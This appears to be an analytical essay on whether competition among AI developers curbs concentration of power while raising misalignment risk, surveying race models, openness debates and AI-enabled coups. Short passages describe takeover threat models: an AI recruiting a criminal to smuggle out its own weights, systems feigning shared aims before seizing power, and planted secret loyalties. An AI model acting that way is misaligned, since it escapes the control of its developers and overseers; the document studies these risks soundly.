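# Competition in AI development as a check on concentrated power and a source of misalignment risk

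## The claim that competition limits power while making AI less safe

Competition in AI development is the contest among companies, and among the governments that back them, to build the most capable AI. Writers on catastrophic risks from AI usually consider this contest dangerous because competitors hurry and so test less. The challenge to that view is that, although competition does cause hurry, it also makes it harder for any one actor to take over, because strong rivals get in the way.

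Suppose three AI companies are roughly level and a fourth is about a year behind. Each of the three plans six months of safety testing before it releases its next system. Then the fourth company catches up. The three now expect to lose customers, and perhaps their lead, if they wait six months, so they cut the testing to two. The fourth company's progress also makes it harder for any of them to dominate, since whoever pulls ahead next will face three capable rivals instead of two. A government that had held the fourth company back, for example by denying it computer chips, would have preserved the other four months of testing but left the industry more concentrated. It is not obvious whether that would be a good trade, and the usual view leaves out trade-offs of this kind.

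### Three risks and their borders

Misalignment risk is the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and escape human control. Misuse risk is the risk that people outside the leading developers and governments use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by attacking a power grid. Concentration of power means that a person, company or state gains control that others can no longer check or reverse.

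The first two terms, misuse and misalignment, are standard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines misuse as a user instructing a system to do harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the system knowingly doing harm that the developer did not intend. Shah and colleagues warn that these categories overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle its trained parameters out of the company, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

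The DeepMind definitions of misuse and misalignment overlap, but they also leave a gap, which matters more here. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its systems to overthrow the government. By the letter of the definitions, this coup is neither misuse nor misalignment, because the developer gave the order and no user or system defied the developer. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, classify much the same event as misuse: a group gets control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work) and uses it to rule the world. In ordinary speech, the coup is both misuse and concentration of power. But competition affects a chief executive planning a coup quite differently from how it affects a terrorist with a downloaded model, so it is cleaner to count the coup as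 concentration of power and keep "misuse" for outsiders.

The boundary with misalignment is less clear. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group could seize a state once AI surpasses human experts in areas such as weapons design and cyber attack. Even dictators today need soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI workers loyal to one leader would remove that need. A company head could also give AI systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, which each generation of systems would then pass to the next. To everyone except the person who planted it, a secretly loyal system would look much like a misaligned one.

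Davidson and colleagues point out that people who use AI to stage a coup may unwittingly rely on systems that only pretend to share their aims. The coup would succeed for a while, and then the systems would seize power for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other humans to keep it in check. Preventing human coups would therefore also remove some misalignment risk.

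### How a lead could turn into dominance

Three evenly matched companies are far from world domination, so people who fear concentrated power need to explain how one of them could achieve it. That company would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires "complete world domination", far more than a large market share.

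The usual account of the path involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress becomes rapid and keeps accelerating. Whether it accelerates depends on how much each improvement in AI raises research output. Suppose AI systems improve AI software by ten per cent. If the improved systems then raise research output by more than ten per cent, the next improvement is larger and progress speeds up. If they raise it by less, the improvements shrink and progress slows. Shah and colleagues, who use this test, think acceleration is plausible enough to plan for, though they also cite economists who don't expect it for a century or more.

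*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the loop. It also reports the sceptics' reply that a brilliant idea still has to get through procurement and production before it changes anything.

A company that is four months ahead when the loop starts could do research much faster than its rivals during those months, and so end up much further ahead. If progress stays gradual, its rivals reach the same level four months later. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. So rivals are most needed as a check on power during an intelligence explosion, but a rival that is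 behind would also be least able to provide one then.

### The common view and the challenge to it

A risk factor is a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Smoking is a risk factor for disease, and one can ask how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked. Similarly, one can ask how much the total risk of an AI catastrophe would fall if developers did not compete.

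On the common view, competition makes AI considerably less safe across every kind of risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists race dynamics among its "risk amplifiers". When one company trims its safety testing to release sooner, its expected market position improves and its competitors' positions get worse, so they trim their testing to keep up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a separate entry because developers in a hurry are more likely to release unsafe systems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, which expresses the same worry about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Some authors, including Rendall and colleagues, hold that a race is dangerous in every respect.

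The challenge runs as follows.

1. Closer rivalry leaves each developer less time and money for safety, which raises misalignment risk.
2. Closer rivalry makes it less likely that any one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, which lowers the risk of concentrated power.
3. So a single cause, rivalry, raises one catastrophic risk and lowers another.
4. So a measure that reduces competition does not automatically reduce the total risk. That depends on the size of each effect.

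The third step follows from the first two, and the fourth is modest. Competition could still be very bad overall, but we can't infer that a measure would make the world safer just because it would slow the race. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject a premise.

Both premises have critics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition need not make AI less safe in every case, because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all push the other way. One can also object to the premise that competition limits power, since a race for dominance produces a winner and is therefore an odd way to prevent dominance. Finally, one can accept both premises and dispute only the relative size of the two effects, holding that misalignment is so much the larger danger that the limit on power hardly matters.

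This kind of conflict between two AI risks also arises within technical alignment research. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current methods for making AI do what its developers want plausibly increase the danger of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably follows human aims will follow bad ones too. They look for methods that reduce one risk without increasing the other, and for social measures to cover the rest, rather than concluding that alignment research is a mistake.

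### Bostrom on openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom 2016) contains an early full statement of the two opposed effects, though its main question is whether the world should want AI developers to release their source code promptly and publish their algorithms and insights freely. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed, issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. The question was topical because OpenAI had recently started up with openness in its name.

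Bostrom judged the long-term effects in terms of two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. This is close to the problem of misalignment. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that such AI empowers to use it for the common good. This problem is wider than concentration of power, because many separate actors can also fail to serve the common good.

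Openness makes the race closer by removing differences between developers. If all of them can use the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, and more of them end up near the front. A close race takes away two options that a developer with a comfortable lead would have. The first is to pause. Suppose a method of control needs six months of extra work after the rest of the system is running. A developer with a one-year lead can do that work, but one with a one-month lead may lose it to somebody less careful. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. The second option is to use safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer with a large lead can use it, even as a stopgap.

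On the political side the close race has an attraction: it makes it less likely that one developer becomes powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom quoted Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who had given this as a reason for the project. If everyone has AI powers, Musk argued, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". (Musk called this a defence against "misuse". In the terms used above he was talking about concentration of power.)

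Bostrom also described how openness could help a small group, using a model he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI needs $k$ key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate $r$ per year. In $y$ years a lone researcher finds a given idea with probability $p = 1 - e^{-ry}$, and all of them with probability $p^k$. A team of $n$ finds a given idea with probability $q = 1 - e^{-rny}$, and all of them with probability $q^k$. The team is therefore $(q/p)^k$ times as likely to find them all, and this ratio grows with the number of missing ideas. If $ry = 0.1$, $n = 10$, and each group has to find three ideas on its own, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If all but one of the ideas are already public, it is only 6.6 times as likely. So where computing power is plentiful and one final insight sets off an intelligence explosion, openness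 raises the chance that a handful of people gain control of the future. Where hardware is the bottleneck, power goes to those who can pay for computers, who are roughly those already in power. This qualifies the second premise, since having more contestants does not guarantee that power stays spread out after one of them wins.

His other political worry was about coordination, because a close race lowers the probability of a singleton, his word for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, but it could also be a regime in which many people share power and have solved their bargaining problems, so one can consistently oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. Bostrom concluded that the lower chance of monopoly is "attractive" but that the lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic". He thought the net political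 effect "seems to be negative" for someone who aims to minimise existential risk, the danger of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He thus accepted that competition both limits power and makes AI less safe, and he came down against the closer race. His verdict relies on the value of global coordination, and a reader who expects a singleton to be a tyranny has good reason to weigh the matter differently.

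He acknowledged leaving much unresolved. He did not quantify the effects, and he could not tell whether hardware or software would be the bottleneck, or whether a world with many AI systems would be easier or harder to control. His judgement on openness is also not exactly a judgement on competition, because openness has effects unrelated to a closer race. Outside researchers can check a developer's safety work, and developers who expect to share the benefits even if they lose have less reason to rush.

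His account of the race hardly covered misuse by outsiders, which was prominent in the wider debate. A few months after the report, the AI researcher Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, weighed the fear that one company would decide an AGI's values against the fear of releasing code that anyone with enough computing power could run. She thought complete secrecy and complete openness were both "really bad" and proposed deciding item by item what to release. For instance, a developer might publish its system's goals but withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving them.

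The largest question Bostrom left open was whose interests count. He raised it several times in the article but discussed how it affects the case for a closer race only in an endnote. In reaching his negative verdict, he gave future generations the same weight as people alive now. He wrote that a closer race is more plausibly desirable on a view that favours existing people, because it raises the chance that the benefits spread widely. A future civilisation could have such vast resources that a small share would benefit a person almost as much as a large one, while a person shut out by a monopolist might get nothing.

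## What is meant by competition

People who call AI development competitive may mean that there are many developers, that the leading ones are evenly matched, that they strongly want to beat one another, or only that development is moving fast. These things can change separately. If two of five leading companies merge, the number of developers falls, but the four that remain may be just as evenly matched and moving just as fast.

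### The variables

The number of actors is the number of companies or governments that can build a system near the frontier (the most capable AI of the day) with their own research and computing power. A firm that resells someone else's model competes in the market but doesn't add to this number.

Competition is closer when a follower would need less time to reach the leader's present capability. Measuring the lead in time is more useful here than comparing test scores because the leader can spend that time on safety.

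Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. It is low if the developer with the slightly better system wins 52 per cent of the time, and high if that developer wins 95 per cent of the time. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites 2025 usage data from the coding tool Cursor, in which the most popular model changed nearly every month, so small leads apparently decided little in that market. They might decide much more in a war, or once AI systems do most AI research.

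Enmity is how much a competitor loses when a rival wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between two states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a winning state a payoff of 0 and a losing state a payoff of −e, where e is the enmity and lies between 0 and 1. A disaster that harms both states gives each of them −1, so if e is 0.9, losing is almost as bad as the disaster. They suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. Enmity in this sense also covers financial loss, so a company that would go bankrupt if its rival won has high enmity even if the two chief executives are on good terms.

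Pace is how much frontier capability improves in a year. Competition can raise it, but so can cheaper chips or a new algorithm, and a monopolist with a large budget might also make fast progress.

Independence has two parts. Actors are independent of one another if no owner, supplier or shared piece of software lets one party decide for all of them. They are independent of government if no government can order all of them to serve its purposes. A company that obeys safety laws is still independent in this second sense if it could refuse to help a president stage a coup. Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI companies as increasingly embedded in national security and defence, and warns of a powerful "tech-military complex". That trend could reduce their independence from government even if the number of companies stays the same.

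### Races and standing rivalry

A race is a contest in which being first to a capability is worth much more than being second. Standing rivalry is a lasting situation in which several independent actors have comparable power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a race needs a clearly defined goal state. By that standard, "there is no GDP race", because countries try to outgrow each other but no level of output ends the contest. For AI, a decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal. If AI doesn't give anyone that advantage, countries that come second can catch up later, and losing is much less frightening.

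This difference affects how much a delay costs. Suppose a developer considers six months of extra testing, which would lower its chance of being first from $p_0$ to $p_1$. If being first is worth $V_1$ and being second is worth $V_2$, the expected cost of the delay is

$$(p_0 - p_1)(V_1 - V_2).$$

Suppose that delaying for tests cuts a developer's chance of being first from 50 to 20 per cent, and that being first is worth 100. If being second is worth 90, the delay lowers the developer's expected value by 3. If being second is worth nothing, the delay lowers it by 30, so the developer has ten times as much reason to skip the tests. Closeness and decisiveness affect how far the chance of being first falls, and enmity affects the difference in value between being first and being second.

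The claim that competition makes AI less safe is mostly about races. The claim that competition limits power is mostly about standing rivalry, because a rival can keep another actor in check only while it remains a rival, and somebody may win a race. This distinction resolves part of the conflict between the two claims, since rivalry can exist without a race. But the same companies can be in both situations at once, and standing rivals may start to race when they come to believe that a decisive strategic advantage is within reach. Ordinary commercial rivalry also takes away some testing time, even when nobody is close to such an advantage.

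Countries have engaged in both kinds of contest over nuclear weapons. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, or even third or fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. The superpowers were very hostile to each other throughout the Cold War, but once both could retaliate, being first to a new weapon no longer meant victory.

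*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that AI resembles the later situation. It says that military AI has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so quickly that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its competitors too. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that got better answers by using more computation to reason before it replied. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. The paper mentions stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as technologies that leak much less. Leads in these have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy.

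Arbel and Tokson also discuss an intelligence explosion, the case that most worries people who believe in a race. They expect diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. This may be right, but it is a forecast, and the o1 example gives it limited support. A leak that takes four months is fast by the standards of weapons programmes but could still be too slow in an intelligence explosion. Another Lowy Institute article takes the opposite view, that the advantage of being first to AGI is so large that it turns a stalemate into a race and gives each side a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does.

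Which contest one has in mind also matters. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two AI races, one among about five companies and the other between the United States and China. The variables can differ greatly between the two. There are more companies than superpowers, for example, and a company would presumably fear a rival company's victory less than a state would fear a foreign state's. The second contest may not be a race yet, since Rendall and colleagues think China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

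### Race talk, racing and winning

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. They think the narrative has some basis in fact, since industry research groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China had announced that they aimed for global leadership. But people can also describe a race against a rival who isn't racing, which is roughly Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

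Talk of a race can be harmful even when there is no race, because it can start one. In Arbel and Tokson's account, a country invests faster because it thinks it is in a race, and its rival sees the investment as aggressive and responds in kind. Each then has new evidence that the race is real. Hostility and the pace of development both increase, although the number of developers and the distance between them may not have changed. People also use talk of a race to argue against regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who defended a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws by saying "we're in a race with China".

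Grace (2026) points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that developers may also go fast, and say they are racing, even when speed is not clearly in their own interest. Their hurry still makes AI less safe.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that an actual race gives developers an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and that it may make conflict more likely. Winning brings a separate danger, even without an accident. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win in any lasting sense, a state would have to disable its competitor permanently, for example by conquering it or by threatening it with annihilation until it submits. A winner that tested its systems thoroughly might keep control of them and still dominate everybody else, so more testing would not remove this danger. Calmer rhetoric would not remove it either if one developer were already far enough ahead.

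### Five cases

If two companies are weeks apart and everyone else is years behind, the competition is very close but has only two actors. The leader loses its lead if it pauses for two months, so the pressure to skip tests is strong. Each company also stops the other from dominating, at least while progress is gradual. But that check depends on a single rival, and it ends if one company buys the other or the two agree to share control.

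Now suppose there are ten companies and one of them is two years ahead. The leader could pause for a year and still be in front, so it has less reason to rush than either company in the pair, even though this industry looks more competitive by number of developers. It is also less constrained, because the other nine may be unable to resist it. How much that matters depends on how decisive a two-year lead is. If two-year-old systems can still defend a computer network well enough, the lead makes the company rich but doesn't let it overpower the others. If they can't, having nine competitors instead of one does little to constrain it.

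Many firms may compete fiercely on price to sell the same open-weight model, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But if only one company can train such a model, there is only one competitor at the frontier. A flaw in the model, or a secret loyalty that its developer planted, reaches every seller's customers. The developer gives up some power because it can't take back downloaded copies, but it can still decide whether to release the next model. This case raises misuse risk more obviously than misalignment risk, because criminals can download the parameters too, while price competition among sellers puts little direct pressure on how the developer tests its models.

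In the fourth case, several companies train their own models and are nearly equal in capability, but one government can command them all. In ordinary times, customers can switch between them, and any statistics on market share would suggest healthy competition. The companies also have the usual reasons to hurry. If the head of government orders the companies to help suppress the opposition, they all comply. This arrangement is particularly bad because competition has reduced the time spent on testing without protecting anyone against the government.

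In the last case, a country merges its AI projects into a national monopoly that races a foreign state, leaving two competitors in the world but only one in each country. Each may prevent the other from ruling the world, but neither limits what the other does to its own citizens. The rivals are likely to be hostile to each other and therefore to rush. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, and would also undermine liberal democracy. Because the same rivalry can limit a government's power abroad and give it a reason to remove limits on its power at home, any claim about concentration of power has to specify over whom the power is held.

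### The expected effects

The table gives the likely effect of raising each variable while the others stay the same. The entries are judgements about direction only.

| Variable that rises | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Raises | Probably raises | Lowers |
| Closeness | Usually raises, but can lower | Unclear | Lowers |
| Decisiveness | Raises in a close contest, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Raises |
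| Enmity | Raises | Probably raises | Unclear |
| Pace | Probably raises | Unclear | Raises |
| Independence from one another | Unclear | Unclear | Lowers |
| Independence from a common government | Unclear | Unclear | Lowers |

Two of the entries for misalignment agree with *Racing to the precipice*, an early mathematical model of an AI race, in which more teams and more enmity can both increase the danger of a disaster. The entry for closeness is less certain. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a very hostile follower that is not too far behind may cut corners because that is its only chance of winning, and it becomes more careful once it has caught up. Decisiveness can also have mixed effects, because a follower with no hope of winning may give up and leave the leader free to take its time.

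A faster pace leaves less time to find faults. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that safety researchers need capable systems to study, so slowing AI down would also slow their work. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) debate whether rapid competition or the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the greater danger to international security. The effect of pace on power is clearer, because the same lead in months matters more when progress is fast.

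Enmity could make power more or less concentrated. Hostile rivals are less likely to collude, but each has more reason to seek dominance before the other does. Independent actors find it harder to agree on a pause, but they are less likely to share the same flaw. A government that controlled every company could demand more testing or less. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wants the military to accept "the risks of imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Most of the misuse column is unclear because much depends on whether a given level of AI capability helps attackers or defenders more (the offence-defence balance).

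The two goals conflict mainly in the first two rows. More actors and smaller gaps between them make it harder for anyone to dominate and usually make AI less safe. Lower decisiveness and a slower pace would probably reduce both dangers. Lower enmity would reduce misalignment risk without clearly concentrating power, and greater independence would spread power without clearly increasing misalignment risk. But a policy that changes one variable will often change another. A government that slows only its rival also widens the gap between them, and a leader that slows down alone lets its followers catch up. A slower pace avoids the conflict only if all the leading developers slow down by about the same amount.

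## How rivalry lowers safety effort

Game theory studies choices where the best option depends on what others do, such as how long to test a system while a rival may be about to release. Most game-theoretic models of AI races support the claim that closer rivalry lowers safety effort. The models differ on how general the effect is, and some conditions reverse it.

### The basic model

Most later models build on *Racing to the precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman released in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016.

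1. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, with every value in that range equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. The losers' precautions make no difference.
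5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if a disaster happens. Here $e$ is enmity, so at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety because nobody could overtake it, so every disaster comes from competition. A real monopolist could still be careless or mistaken, so the model probably overstates the effect of rivalry.

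Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's lead over the runner-up $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the runner-up can win only by going below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. So the runner-up overtakes if

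$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \Delta / e.$$

To stay in front, the leader has to choose a safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \min(1,\ \Delta / e).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from losing and almost 0.4 from cutting its own precautions and winning. At 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so it has no reason to overtake. The leader wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could win with complete safety.

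The average lead shrinks as the number of teams grows. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. If $n$ teams fall at random in that range, they divide it into $n + 1$ gaps with the same average length. The lead is one of these gaps, so it averages $1/(n+1)$, and the average risk of disaster is $n/(n+1)$, which is 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. The paper's general formula, $1 - \mu/(e(n+1))$ when $\mu$ is at most $e$, gives the same results.

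These numbers assume that the weakest possible team could draw level with the strongest just by dropping all its precautions, so they aren't forecasts. The pattern is more useful. The first rival raises the risk from zero to 67 per cent, and the next three together add only 17 percentage points. If reality is similar, most of the loss of safety comes with the move from one developer to two, and someone who already accepts two developers gives up much less safety by accepting five.

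### What the teams know

*Racing to the precipice* also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Capability range and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| $\mu = 3$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 15% | 30% |
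| $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$ | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting safety would win it. Which of the other two cases is safer depends on the situation. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the large risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team's capability is public, even a strong leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close.

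The first of these mechanisms also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. When teams know only their own capability, an additional team makes it less likely that the winner is weak. At enmity 0.5 with capabilities ranging up to 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. With capabilities ranging only up to 1, the risk rises from 56 per cent with two teams to 72 per cent with five. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5 per cent.

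Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommend reducing enmity and, in most situations, mergers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends their model to firms that share the winner's profits, which should reduce enmity because each firm loses less if a rival wins.

### Luck, and the systems of the losers

In the basic model the team with the slightly higher score always wins. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft that later appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, let luck play a part. If a developer's score exceeds its rival's by $d$, it wins with probability

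$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m d)},$$

where $m$ measures decisiveness. Take two equally capable developers with the same level of safety, and let one of them cut its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent if $m$ is 1, to 65 per cent if $m$ is 6, and to 88 per cent if $m$ is 20. Corner-cutting pays much better in the decisive race. Emery and colleagues find that decisive races are at least as dangerous under most assumptions, and that when $m$ is close to zero both developers choose complete safety. They expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computers, and less so if nobody knows which algorithms will work.

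Luck also changes how information affects safety. Developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, and cut more corners when they learn that they are close. In a simulation with two quite hostile developers ($e = 0.9$), public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ was above about 6. Below that, the reduction in competition outweighed the extra corner-cutting. The "information hazard" in the basic model therefore comes partly from its assumption that even a tiny lead decides who wins.

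Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, the risk rises, both because developers who are behind tend to be less careful and because each developer can rely partly on the others' precautions, as countries do with cuts in carbon emissions. This version fits standing rivalry better, because several companies' systems would be in use at the same time.

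Stafford and colleagues find that better safety research can increase the risk of disaster, because competitors may respond by deploying more powerful technology. Suppose a state can deploy a strong version of a technology with a 20 per cent chance of disaster or a weaker version with a 2 per cent chance, and it chooses the weaker one. If researchers then reduce the strong version's risk to 6 per cent, the state may decide that the extra capability is worth it, and the actual risk triples. Further research would eventually make everyone safer, but in their model states can use the early gains to increase performance instead.

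### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider how firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

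They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose winning the race brings a firm 10, but AGI carries an expected loss from catastrophe of 15 for everyone, whoever builds it. No firm would build it alone, since that would be worth −5. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −15, while a firm that joins has some chance of −5. Dziuda gives this reasoning in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It would explain why the heads of some AI companies warn of catastrophe and keep building.

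*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, in which firms decide when to invest. In the model's "suicide region", competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose by doing so.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more money or computing power per firm always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the danger also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical size. More resources can let firms invest in both safety and speed when there are few of them, but make AGI more dangerous in a crowded market. Aside from the benefit of delaying AGI, a limit on computing power could therefore help when there are many competitors and do harm when there are few.

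They find that consolidation can help in some circumstances, and that binding commitments can too, because a firm that credibly slows down gives its rivals a reason to slow down. A cautious public project can also make the race safer, even though it adds a competitor. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that puts safety before speed would also encourage private firms to be more cautious. All these results concern when AGI arrives and how safe it is, not who controls it.

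### When rivals hold back

In the models so far, the race ends when somebody wins a prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead earn profits continuously, and each earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does. Each can speed up, slow down or pause development at any time. Knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms can develop AI. There is no risk of disaster as long as the better of the two systems stays within what that knowledge covers. Beyond that point, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the system moves further past it.

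Consider two firms that are level and exactly at the limit of what is safe. They can both race, or they can both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Let $G$ be the growth rate of profits when both race, $g$ the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, and $\lambda$ a constant yearly rate of disaster once they are past the limit. Both do better by holding back if

$$\lambda > (1 - g)\,G.$$

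If profits would grow by 20 per cent a year at full speed and safety advances at half that speed, restraint lowers growth by 10 percentage points. The firms therefore prefer restraint only when the risk of disaster is above about 10 per cent a year. This threshold is alarmingly high because each firm counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier if the firms also care about the harm to everyone else.

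For restraint to hold, each firm must prefer it and expect the other to stick to it. In the model, firms race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When the danger is high, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. The leader pauses some distance past the safe limit and waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up.

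*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the prospect of a larger shared catastrophe does not restrain competitors. This conflicts less than it seems to with Fudenberg and Koh's paper, because the first paper describes a race for a decisive strategic advantage, while Fudenberg and Koh describe an ongoing rivalry in which a firm that pauses keeps its customers and can resume later.

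Information also plays a different role in the two kinds of contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is harmful because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In *Racing to the precipice*, the teams choose once, so they can use information only to learn how close the race is. When teams choose repeatedly, they can also use it to notice that a rival has abandoned restraint.

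Competition can even make firms too slow to release a product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. An early release wins market share, but it also reveals to both firms whether the technology is safe. If private tests are good, an early release teaches little, and the firms may still rush to win market share. If private tests are poor and the two products are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. But similarity generally makes a rush more likely, because a firm whose product would turn out safe can expect that its rival's would too, and that the rival would have taken the customers while the firm was testing. Firms in this model can withdraw an unsafe product after one period, so the model suits unreliable chatbots better than an AI that has escaped human control.

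### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play a race game for money and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran an imaginary company against one other person. In every round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

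The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect only 6.8 each. Yet neither of the Unsafe players could do better by switching to Safe alone, because someone who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect 5.4.

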